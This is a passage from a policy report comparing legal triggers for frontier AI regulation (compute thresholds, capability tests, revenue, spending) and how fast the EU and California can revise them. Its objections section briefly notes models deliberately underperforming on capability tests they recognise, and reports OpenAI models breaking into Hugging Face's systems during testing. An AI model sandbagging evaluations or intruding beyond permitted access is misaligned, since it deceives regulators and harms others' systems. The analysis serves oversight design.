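| Scheduled, 4.5 times a year | 2.0 × 10^27; none | 2.0 × 10^27; 15 | 2.0 × 10^27; 22 |
| Scheduled, doubling every year | 4.0 × 10^26; 10 | 4.0 × 10^26; 26 | 4.0 × 10^26; 33 |
| A tenth of the largest run, or the top 15 models | 2.0 × 10^26; 15 | 2.0 × 10^27; 15 | 6.4 × 10^27; 15 |
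| A budget that buys 10^26 today | 2.2 × 10^26; 14 | 2.2 × 10^26; 29 | 2.2 × 10^26; 37 |
| Largest published model, at least 10^26 | 10^26; 19 | 8.1 × 10^26; 21 | 2.6 × 10^27; 21 |
| Lowered by measured efficiency | 1.1 × 10^25; 34 | 1.1 × 10^25; 49 | 1.1 × 10^25; 56 |

The rules tied to the largest run or to rank keep the workload constant in all three cases, provided the number of competitors does not change. The dollar rule keeps it constant only in the slowdown, when spending on training is roughly flat. On trend, spending triples every year, and so does the ratio of the largest run to the threshold. The efficiency rule more than doubles the workload even in the slowdown, and the counts of models it covers are probably too low because public databases omit many smaller models.

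Coverage of dangerous capabilities can change even when the workload stays constant. With a threshold at a tenth of the largest run, the least capable model above it has about 18 times the effective compute of today's 10^26 models in the slowdown scenario, about 180 times on trend, and nearly 600 times in the overshoot.

### Models that drop below a rising threshold

On trend, a threshold at a tenth of the largest run reaches 10^27 after a year and a half, and today's largest model no longer exceeds it. If efficiency triples each year, after eleven months a new developer could match that model while staying below the threshold. The same would be possible after nine months in an overshoot and nineteen in a slowdown. Erben and colleagues regard the failure to account for efficiency gains as the most critical limitation of thresholds linked to the largest run.

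One remedy is to keep a model under the law once it has crossed the threshold. Its developer would keep protecting the weights and reporting incidents for as long as anyone used the model. At 15 new models a year, the regulator would be responsible for up to 45 after three years, although older models should need less work. This remedy would not cover a new model from another company that had the same capabilities but used less training compute.

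A ceiling deals with part of that problem by limiting how far the index can raise the threshold, while a floor limits how far it can fall. For a threshold tied to the largest run, the combined formula is

T(t) = min(U, max(L, f × M(t)))

where L is the floor and U the ceiling. With a floor of 10^26 and a ceiling of 3 × 10^26, the threshold reaches the ceiling after nine months on trend, six months in an overshoot and just over three years in a slowdown. It then stays fixed until someone with the legal power to do so raises the ceiling. That person would have to explain why models below the new number no longer need attention, ideally with test results. A ceiling still does not lower the threshold as algorithms improve, so it slows the loss of coverage without preventing it.

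Floors matter most for rules that can lower a threshold a lot. Without a floor, a top-ten rule could cover very small models when few companies are competing, and an efficiency rule could eventually cover university projects.

### Outliers and secret totals

A single unusually large run can change other developers' duties. Suppose one company trains a model with 5 × 10^27 operations while nobody else exceeds 10^27. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run jumps from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26, and about ten of the 15 models a year that would have exceeded the old threshold fall below the new one. If the formula uses the largest run to date, the effect lasts until other developers catch up, which takes about 13 months if training compute grows on trend and almost five years in a slowdown.

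One such outlier occurred in 2018, when the image-recognition model ResNet-101 accounted for about 78 percent of the training compute of all notable models in Kumar and Manning's data. They excluded that year's share when choosing the range for their forecast.

Erben and colleagues suggest following the overall trend of frontier models instead of the largest one. For example, a regulator could use the geometric mean of the five largest models. If the largest were five times bigger, the mean would rise by 38 percent and the median would not change. Averaging over time also softens a jump but makes the index lag. When growth is on trend, the latest quarterly figure is about 1.8 times the geometric mean of the last four, and in an overshoot it is about 2.2 times that mean. Regulators can compensate by setting the threshold at a larger fraction of the index.

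Averages do not help when developers keep their totals secret. If a regulator relied on public estimates, a tenth of the largest run would be 5 × 10^25 operations using Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, or 10^26 using Sacks's figure for leading models. Erben and colleagues also warn that leading laboratories might disclose information strategically to influence the threshold. The developer of the largest model is above the threshold whatever total it announces, so its announcement affects only whether the law covers its competitors. Announcing a high figure would exempt some of them, while staying silent could keep the threshold low and leave them covered.

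Compulsory, confidential reporting would remove most of this influence. The EU already requires providers to notify the Commission about models above 10^25. But the monthly reports in Becker's bill, as Data Governance Signal describes them, would show how a company divides its computing between activities, not how much it used to train each model. If the threshold were published, anyone could multiply it by ten to learn the largest developer's total. A regulator could hide the exact figure by rounding the threshold or basing it on the average of several developers.

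### Giving developers time to plan

Erben and colleagues also object that a threshold linked to the largest run would leave developers unsure of their duties. They suggest that regulators publish non-binding ranges for future thresholds, calculated from recent growth in training compute. A minimum period between changes would add stability, and an emergency procedure would allow for unexpected breakthroughs.

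The uncertainty does more harm when a threshold can fall. If the threshold falls during training, a developer that planned to stay below it may suddenly need a safety framework, whereas if it rises, the developer has at worst prepared for duties that no longer apply. Falling thresholds are a serious problem for efficiency rules and rankings. Under a dollar rule, the compute threshold can also fall when rental prices rise. A threshold tied to the largest run to date rarely falls, because it does so only if someone corrects an earlier figure.

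The law could solve this by applying the threshold in force when training starts, as SB 1047 did with prices. But a developer might then start a run early and keep training the same model for years under the old threshold. Having the old threshold expire after six months would prevent this while still covering the usual length of a training run.

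## Triggers based on capability or on the developer

An indexed threshold can stay close to the largest training runs, but it is still set in operations or dollars, so it can cover a weak model whose developer wasted computing and miss a strong one that needed little. A capability trigger instead bases duties on what a model can do in tests, while a developer trigger bases them on features of the company, such as its revenue or research spending.

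### A capability test for the EU

The EU AI Act already contains an unfinished capability trigger. Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and using more than 10^25 operations in training only creates a presumption that they do. The Act calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks" but does not specify a test or score, though the Commission can add them. Until it does, providers have to notify the Commission only about models that exceed 10^25 operations or result from a large modification of a systemic-risk model.

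A companion to Erben and colleagues' study for the Joint Research Centre proposes tests that could fill this gap. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest six:

- MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects
- GPQA-diamond, which has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour
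- the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems
- HumanEval, which has short programming tasks
- 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model repairs real software
- a reduced version of MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering

They tried a version with the first four tests on 33 models. To combine the results, they used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum that best captures the differences between models. With each result expressed as a fraction from 0 to 1, the formula is

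Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

This single number accounts for 69 percent of the variation in the results. A regulator would choose a reference model and cover every model that scores at least as high. As an illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, which sets the threshold at 0.99. They thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic choice by July 2025.

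| Model | Training compute | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 (estimate) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.11 |

The EU's compute threshold covers Llama 3.1 405B but not Qwen-2.5 72B, while this capability threshold would do the opposite. The trial was a rough demonstration with known faults, so its exact scores deserve little weight, but it illustrates how differently the two kinds of trigger can treat the same models.

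Providers could run the tests themselves, following exact instructions from the regulator. To save money, they would test in stages. A model that scored below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The next cut-offs are 40 percent on GPQA-diamond and 45 percent on MATH, and only the remaining models would take the more expensive programming tests. The proposal does not include a rule for models that meet only one of those two cut-offs, as Llama 3.1 405B does.

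Small differences in test results matter near the threshold. The November 2024 version of Mistral Large scored 0.94, and four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond's 198 questions would have taken it past GPT-4o. When Hobbhahn and colleagues added random errors of about five percentage points to the results, roughly 4 percent of model pairs swapped places. They consider the method robust enough for practical use, but the pairs that swap tend to have similar scores, so the errors mostly affect models close to the threshold. A regulator could therefore repeat the tests itself whenever a score falls within, say, 0.1 of the threshold.

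It is harder to decide when to test. Providers have to estimate their training compute before the main run starts, when the only evidence of capability is a forecast from smaller models. They could test saved copies of the model during training, then the finished model before anyone uses it, and again after each major improvement. According to Recital 111 of the Act, a model's full range of capabilities may become clearer after its release, so even these tests may not be enough.

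### Rebuttal and designation

A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations can use test results to argue that the model is an exception, but the extra duties apply while the Commission decides. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

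Under its guidelines, the Commission also considers how far a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, but this margin becomes less informative as training runs grow. If the largest run uses 10^27 operations, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 uses five times the threshold but a twentieth of the largest run's compute. Its provider might have a good case that the model is not among the most advanced.

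The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25. The criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, include the number of parameters, training data, training compute, test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The annex does not weight the criteria, so officials could designate one model mainly for its test scores and another mainly for its number of users. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must then wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" for the request.

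Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a "flexible yet uncertain legal category". Because the category is flexible, a developer whose model falls below the 10^25 threshold cannot tell in advance whether the Commission will designate the model.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. These powers make a capability trigger more practical because officials no longer have to rely on the scores that providers choose to submit.

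### The number of users

Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure reach, which it defines as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Every month, companies that offer a model would report how many users had sent it more than a minimum number of requests. The regulator would add up these counts, since several companies may offer the same model.

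Röttger and colleagues reject downloads and internet searches as substitutes because these measure popularity better than use. Surveys would fail because few people know which version of a model they are using. Röttger and colleagues expect companies to start reporting at thousands of users, but would treat reach as a source of systemic risk only when a model has millions of users.

Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned that a widely used model with political or cultural biases could gradually influence what a society believes. A fairly weak model can do this, so a trigger based on user numbers would cover many models far behind the frontier. It would also miss a dangerous model that its developer had not yet released. They accept that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes. In a law about catastrophic risk, user numbers are therefore more useful for deciding which capable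 models to examine first than as a trigger.

### A capability definition for the United States

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, define frontier models. After consulting companies, the agency would write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address, and update it regularly. A federal definition could also keep state laws from diverging.

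Under a definition based on dangerous capabilities, a model would not lose its coverage merely because its competitors had improved, as it could under the EU's relative definition. But the proposal does not specify the tests, the passing score or the interval between updates. It also assumes that only a "relatively small number of models" will need exceptional rules. If better algorithms let a hundred developers build models that could help someone make a biological weapon, a capability definition would have to cover all of those models. Congress would need to decide in advance whether the definition should cover every dangerous model or only a small number of them.

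### Objections to capability tests

The most practical objection to capability triggers is that test results come late. By the time a developer can test a finished model, thieves can steal its weights and employees may already be using it. A model can also cause harm during the test, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Testing saved copies during training gives some warning, but the developer must secure its computers and plan for a shutdown before it has any results. A capability trigger therefore suits duties that can wait for a test, such as an outside audit before release.

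Tests also saturate: the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose dropping a test once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its maximum, and reviewing the whole set every six months. In 2025 they already suspected that HumanEval had reached that point. The highest possible score on their formula is 4.9. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, scored 3.1, more than halfway from GPT-4o's score to the maximum.

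Saturation causes more trouble for a definition that follows the frontier than for one that fixes a level of capability. A regulator can check whether a model is as capable as GPT-4o using tests that are hard for GPT-4o, since a model with a perfect score has clearly passed. But identifying the most advanced models of 2026 requires tests that are still hard for those models. Each time the regulator replaces a test, it must also run the reference model on the new one so that scores from different years are comparable.

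A low score can also come from a poor test. In the trial, DeepSeek-R1 scored −2.66 and came 31st of 33 models because it kept reaching the output limit before it gave an answer. DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built from, scored 1.83. R1's low score was an accident, but a developer could produce the same result on purpose by choosing unfavourable settings or training its model to fail the questions.

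Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputational harm to discourage this. That deterrent works only if the scores are public, since a developer could otherwise give the regulator a low score in confidence and advertise a higher one. They also propose stronger remedies: banning training on the test questions, allowing hidden questions, and replacing the developer's result with the regulator's if the regulator got substantially better performance with the same methods.

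A model might also underperform without its developer's knowledge, if it recognizes a test and has learned in training to avoid the consequences of a high score. Neither a ban nor a threat to the developer's reputation would prevent that. The regulator can use training compute as a cross-check. If a model trained with 10^26 operations performs like one trained with 10^24, someone should find out why before exempting it.

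Tests of general ability can miss dangerous specialized models. In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) report that a specialized model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 on a test of picking out objects in images, while a general model with 3 billion scored 73.4. A specialized model for designing viruses could likewise be dangerous and still fail every question about law or history. Tests for particular dangers would help, but only with dangers that people have anticipated. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has observed in existing ones.

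Developers can contest the choice of tests, the weights and the settings. *Beyond FLOPs* criticizes compute thresholds but still calls for clear numerical rules, warning that "a multi-part qualitative test" would create too much uncertainty. That criticism applies more to Annex XIII than to a published formula with a passing score. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds as the best tool for reducing the regulatory burden. Without a compute threshold, the developer of a small model might have to run tests just to learn that it had no duties.

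### Compute first, then a capability test

A two-stage law would answer several of these objections. A developer whose model crosses a low compute threshold would have to secure and test it, and a high enough capability score would then trigger the heavier duties. This applies Heim and Koessler's argument for using compute as a first filter.

Between revisions, the compute threshold must stay below the amount needed to reach a worrying capability. Suppose reaching that capability takes 10^26 training operations today. Developers could reach it with 10^25 operations after 2.1 years if efficiency triples every year, or after one year if efficiency grows tenfold every year. A testing threshold of 10^25 operations would need revision within that time.

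General tests require little money or staff time. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a test should cost no more than $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than three days. At those limits, running six tests on a model would cost $6,000 and take 18 working days. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about 40 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2027, so testing them all would cost $240,000 and require about three full-time staff. Even if public databases miss three in four models, the total across all developers would be under $1 million and about a dozen staff.

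Tests of whether a model can help with weapons or hacking cost far more than general capability tests, because they need experts and realistic exercises. Officials could use a model's general score to decide whether it needs these tests. They would still need enough skill to check the results, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* concludes that California must strengthen its ability to evaluate models.

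The tests will also miss some dangerous models above the compute threshold. Suppose 95 percent of dangerous models exceed the threshold and the tests identify 90 percent of those. The heavier duties then reach 85.5 percent of dangerous models, compared with 95 percent if they applied to every model above the threshold. A legislature that adds tests should therefore lower the compute threshold at the same time.

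A two-stage law works well if spending slows. A developer that stays at 2 × 10^25 operations for years would never reach California's threshold, but the two-stage law would require it to test each new model. In an overshoot, the number of models to test rises only slightly, from about 40 a year to 44. But if the passing score stays fixed, most models near the frontier will eventually exceed it, regardless of spending.

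### Revenue

SB 53's $500 million revenue condition is easy to apply because companies already track their revenue and auditors can check it. Developers can also tell when they are approaching the threshold. Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, which was the main issue in the 2026 dispute over small firms, but it is a poor measure of what the company's models can do.

Revenue also lags behind training compute. Suppose a laboratory has $50 million in yearly revenue, its revenue triples every year, and its largest model used 10^26 operations. Its revenue reaches $500 million after 2.1 years. By then its largest run has grown to 2 × 10^26 operations in a slowdown, 2.3 × 10^27 on trend and 7.8 × 10^27 in an overshoot. The heavier duties start at the same time in all three cases, because investors fund the faster growth and their money doesn't count as revenue. Under SB 53,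 the laboratory would also have until the following January before those duties applied.

In a slowdown, a developer's revenue can keep rising as it sells access to its existing models. More companies then cross the revenue threshold even though their models have hardly changed.

### Research spending

A threshold for research spending would cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales. The FRONTIER Act as introduced used one, but required both $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over 36 months. A laboratory could spend $5 billion without entering the tier for large developers if its revenue did not exceed $50 million. Replacing "and" with "or" would close that gap but would also bring in companies with modest revenue and little AI research, so the simplest solution is to drop the revenue condition.

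Spending is harder to verify than revenue because companies can classify it in different ways. A company that buys $3 billion of chips and uses them for five years could report $3 billion in the first year or $600 million each year. With a threshold of $1 billion a year, the company would be covered for one year if it reported the full amount up front, and never if it spread the amount over five years. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month period reduces this problem, since three years at $600 million is $1.8 billion, well above the threshold.

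A fixed spending threshold can miss smaller developers in a slowdown. Suppose a laboratory spends $300 million a year and the threshold is $1 billion. The laboratory crosses the threshold after 1.1 years if its spending triples annually, and after about eight months in an overshoot. If its spending stays flat, it never crosses, even though better chips and algorithms keep improving its models. A developer already above the threshold remains covered in a slowdown, and also if it moves money from large training runs to experiments.

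Michigan's H.B. 4668 covers developers that spend $100 million a year on compute and $5 million on the model in question. By Clark's method, $5 million bought about 5 × 10^24 operations in 2024. If hardware keeps improving at its recent rate, the same amount will buy about 1.4 × 10^25 by the end of 2026. The single-model condition is therefore now close to the EU's threshold, and the amount of compute it represents rises as chips get cheaper. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* cites the bill as an example of states choosing different definitions, which makes compliance more complicated.

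### Regulating companies in place of models

A law could go further and base its trigger on the developer alone. Any company that spent more than a set amount on AI development would need a safety framework, secure computers and a system for reporting incidents. These duties would apply to all its models, including unreleased ones.

Many existing duties suit a trigger based on the developer, since a company can write one framework and use it for several models. Such a trigger would also cover the models that Anthropic says it trained with less than 10^26 operations. Officials would no longer have to decide whether a model's training compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic data or to train the parent of a distilled model. They would still need a way to choose which models to test, and a company-wide rule alone would miss a small laboratory with an unusually capable model.

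The next table applies several rules to four invented developers. The leading developer has $10 billion in revenue, spends $10 billion a year on AI and has trained a model using 10^27 operations. The funded laboratory has no revenue, spends $2 billion and has trained a highly capable model using 3 × 10^26 operations. The retailer has $50 billion in revenue, spends $150 million on AI and has trained a weak customer-service model using 2 × 10^25 operations. The efficient laboratory has $20 million in revenue, spends $60 million and has trained a highly capable model, also using 2 × 10^25 operations.

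| Rule for the heavier duties | Leading developer | Funded laboratory | Retailer | Efficient laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Training compute above 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Revenue above $500 million | Covered | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| SB 53: 10^26 and $500 million in revenue | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
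| FRONTIER Act as introduced, large developers | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| AI spending above $1 billion a year | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Capability test for models above 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Exempt after testing | Covered |

If the tests work, only the two-stage rule covers all three capable models and exempts the weak one. It also imposes the heaviest burden on the efficient laboratory, which has the least money. A legislature could reduce that burden by paying for the audit or having government evaluators run the tests. Exempting the laboratory because it is small would leave any danger from its model unexamined.

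### How the options compare

The entries below are judgements about typical cases. Over-capture and under-capture refer to a law meant to cover models with dangerous capabilities.

| Trigger | Can developers predict it? | Can outsiders verify it? | Over-capture | Under-capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Yes, before training | Fairly well, from chips and running time | Weak models that used a lot of compute | Grows as algorithms improve; worst in a slowdown |
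| A fraction of the largest run | Roughly, from published trends | Only if developers report their totals | Low | High, because models matching an earlier frontier escape |
| The top N models or developers | Poorly; it depends on competitors | Poorly; neighbouring totals are too close | High when few companies compete | High when many do |
| Dollar cost of training | Fairly well, if prices are stable | Fairly well, from chips and prices | Expensive but weak models | Grows as chips and algorithms improve |
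| Compute threshold lowered with efficiency | Poorly; it can fall during training | Only with repeated testing | High, including small developers | Low, if measurements are prompt |
| Capability test alone | Poorly before training | Well, if officials can repeat the tests | Low, if the tests are relevant | Late results, underperformance and unknown dangers |
| Low compute threshold, then a test | Well for testing, less well for the heavier duties | Fairly well at both stages | Low | Models below the threshold, and test failures |
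| EU designation below 10^25 | Poorly | Fairly well, with the Commission's powers | Low | High, if officials do not find the model |
| Number of users | Fairly well after release | Only from companies' reports | High, including popular weak models | High, including all unreleased models |
| Revenue | Well | Well, from audited accounts | Large companies with minor models | Funded laboratories with few sales |
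| Company-wide AI spending | Well | Fairly well, if the law defines spending | Large companies doing harmless research | Small, efficient laboratories |

A law can combine triggers. For example, it could require a safety framework based on company-wide spending and use a two-stage rule to decide which models need an audit. Each addition gives officials something else to keep current. SB 53 uses two numbers, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced used five. A two-stage rule needs a compute threshold, a set of tests, their weights and a passing score. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the tests and the score twice a year.

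## Revising the number in law

The procedure for revising the numbers in any legal trigger determines how far out of date they become. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations unless Parliament or the member states object. In California, a state department advises the Legislature each year, but only the Legislature can change the threshold of 10^26 operations.

### The routes to a new number

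Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. Delegated acts are regulations that the Commission adopts under powers a statute grants it, so the legislature does not have to pass the statute again. The Act sets no date for a review, which leaves the timing largely to the Commission.

The Commission drafts the act, consults experts from the member states and normally invites public comments for four weeks. After it adopts the act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object. Either can extend this period to six months, and either can block the act by objecting. An act adopted in mid-January 2027 could take effect in mid-April or, with an extension, in mid-July. If drafting and consultation take six months, the whole process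 takes nine to twelve months.

The 2023 US executive order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, with no vote by Congress. In September 2024, more than ten months after the order, the department proposed a rule that kept the threshold at 10^26 operations. It had not adopted a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

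California's vetoed SB 1047 also relied on regulations. According to the bill summary on LegiPlex, a legislative database, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the definition of a covered model by 1 January 2027 and every year after. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the regulations. Under the bill text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the original definition would have stayed in force if the agency missed the first deadline. California's ordinary rulemaking procedure allows at least 45 days for public comment and 30 working days for legal review, so each update would probably have taken at least three months after the agency published a draft.

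SB 53 has the longest revision process. The Department of Technology sends recommendations to the Legislature, where a member must introduce a bill and both houses must pass it before the governor can sign it. California bills usually take effect the following January, according to Moses's LessWrong post *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). A faster change requires an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, or another route such as a budget bill.

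| Regime | Who makes the change | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | 9 to 12 months, including 3 to 6 for objections |
| 2023 US order | Secretary of Commerce | No final rule after almost 15 months |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | State agency, with a board's approval | At least 3 months from a published draft |
| SB 53 | Legislature and governor | About 12 months from the Department's report |

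### How SB 53 lost its rulemaking power

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General change the threshold, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing. The draft defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. From 2027, the Attorney General could have redefined the term by regulation every year, and the original definition would have applied until the first regulation.

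The draft limited this power to keeping the law focused on well-resourced developers at the frontier. The Attorney General could have updated the definition as the frontier moved, but extending it to poorer developers, or to developers far behind the frontier, would have required a new statute. If he found that such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the draft required him to send the Legislature a proposal promptly.

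By September, legislators had removed the power and replaced it with the Department's yearly report. The committee's September analysis lists this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade association wanted amendments. The original arrangement was open to reasonable objection because the Attorney General would also have enforced the law, and so would have decided which companies he could sue.

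Other amendments on the same list made the compute threshold more important. In the July draft, the threshold of 10^26 operations determined which developers were covered, and the duties applied to all of their foundation models. The final law applies the duties only to models that themselves exceed the threshold. Under the July draft, Anthropic would have had to publish reports on the 2026 models that it says it trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

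Legislators also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. The July draft included any loss of control of a model that damaged "rights in money or property", with no minimum amount. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would probably have met that definition, since responding to an intrusion costs money.

### The Department of Technology's first review

The Department's first report is due by 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* in California's register of agency reports showed no filing, and no report was public by early December.

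The Department has to recommend whether and how to update three definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. According to the California Department of Technology, the law requires it to take five factors into account:

1. similar thresholds for managing catastrophic risk in international standards or in federal law, guidance or regulations
2. input from academics, industry, the open-source community, government bodies and others
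3. whether developers can tell, before training or releasing a model, that the law will cover them
4. how simple it is to determine whether the law covers a person or model
5. whether outsiders can verify that determination

The last three factors favour training compute and revenue over capability tests, whose results arrive late and are harder to interpret. None of the five factors covers how dangerous a particular model is or how quickly algorithms improve, but the Department must also assess recent evidence and make sure the definitions reflect technological developments.

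The July draft gave the Attorney General almost the same five factors. In the final law, the main addition to the first factor is that the Department must align with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as this fits the purposes of SB 53. Congress has not enacted such a definition. If it passed a law with a threshold of 10^26, the Department would find it harder to recommend 10^25.

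Commentators disagree about which error the yearly review is meant to prevent. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the review as a remedy for "scope creep" as more developers cross the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) emphasizes that better algorithms could produce riskier models below 10^26. Its example is DeepSeek's models, which fell below the threshold even though US government tests found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. Being easier to hijack makes the models less secure but does not establish that they could contribute to a catastrophe.

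The Department may not have enough evidence. Its public consultation closed on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident in July and Anthropic's statement about its training compute in December. The Department can still consider both, but contributors could not discuss them. It also asked contributors not to submit confidential information and plans to publish the responses with names attached. Developers therefore could not use the consultation to disclose confidential training totals, the figures the Department most needs.

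Incident data may also arrive too late. The Office of Emergency Services must begin its own yearly reports of anonymized information about critical safety incidents by the same 1 January deadline. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold, so the yearly reports may contain little information about models the threshold should cover but misses.

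LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the legal research institute's comments on the expert report behind SB 53, warned that state agencies may lack the capacity or knowledge to update definitions. It recommended that whoever updates them be competent and have enough resources. The Department usually oversees the state's information technology projects, which may not prepare it to estimate algorithmic efficiency. According to the Carnegie guide *Trust but Verify*, early decisions about which companies to cover will affect how California manages AI risks for years.

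### The Commission's position on 10^25

The Commission has considered reviewing the compute threshold but has not committed to a new number. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal note listed the review among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. The Commission was therefore more likely to reconsider the number than to develop the other criteria that could make it less important.

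Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had still not promised one. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. External experts writing for the Joint Research Centre had already recommended 10^26. The threshold was still 10^25 in early December 2026.

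One reason to wait is that the Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August, and changing the threshold at the same time would have left providers unsure which of their models it would examine. Another is that providers of ordinary models above 10^25 can already ask for an exemption, although each request takes up officials' time.

Negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. If the largest training run has since grown by a factor of 4.5 each year, it is now 91 times as large, and a threshold that kept pace would be about 9 × 10^26. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year, a threshold that still corresponded to the original level of capability would be about 4 × 10^23. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would therefore only partly restore its position relative to the largest training run, and would move it further from the original level of capability.

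### Converting delay into error

If a quantity grows by a factor of g a year and an amendment arrives d years late, the threshold is wrong by a factor of

g^d

For example, growth of 4.5 times a year for 18 months gives a factor of 4.5^1.5, or about 9.5. The table applies the formula to the three spending cases and to a threefold yearly gain in efficiency.

| Delay | Slowdown (1.4 times a year) | Trend (4.5 times) | Overshoot (8 times) | Efficiency (3 times) |
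|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 12 months | 1.4 | 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| 18 months | 1.7 | 9.5 | 23 | 5.2 |
| 24 months | 2.0 | 20 | 64 | 9 |

Suppose a regulator wants to cover models within a factor of ten of the largest training run. If revising the threshold takes 18 months and the largest run grows on trend, the old threshold will by then cover models down to about one ninety-fifth of the largest. At 15 new models a year per order of magnitude, that is about 30 models a year instead of 15. For a regulator who wants to hold capability constant, the old threshold becomes too high. After the same 18 months, a developer can match a model that needed 10^26 operations with only 1.9 × 10^25. If efficiency grows by a factor of two to ten each year, the threshold will be too high by a factor of 2.8 to 32.

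California's ordinary timetable is close to this example. Public input ends in June 2026, and a bill based on the first report would normally take effect nineteen months later, in January 2028. If the trend continues, compute for the largest training run would grow almost elevenfold in that time. Under the July 2025 draft, a regulation from the Attorney General could have applied a year earlier, on the day the Department's report is due.

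A regulator can compensate by forecasting. If an amendment takes d years to come into force and then applies for R years, the threshold should suit the middle of that period. For a threshold set at a fraction f of the largest run M, this gives

T = f × M × g^(d + R/2)

Suppose the largest run uses 10^27 operations, f is a tenth, and both the delay and the interval between revisions are one year. The middle of the period is then 1.5 years away. If the largest run keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, the threshold should be 10^26 × 4.5^1.5, or about 9.5 × 10^26, and 15 new models a year would exceed it. If spending slows instead, the largest run halfway through the period would use only 1.7 × 10^27 operations, and three or four new models a year would exceed the threshold. With a delay of three months and revisions every six months, the threshold would be 2.1 × 10^26, and about 11 models a year would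 exceed it in a slowdown. A faster procedure therefore reduces the damage from a bad forecast.

### Speed, certainty and democratic control

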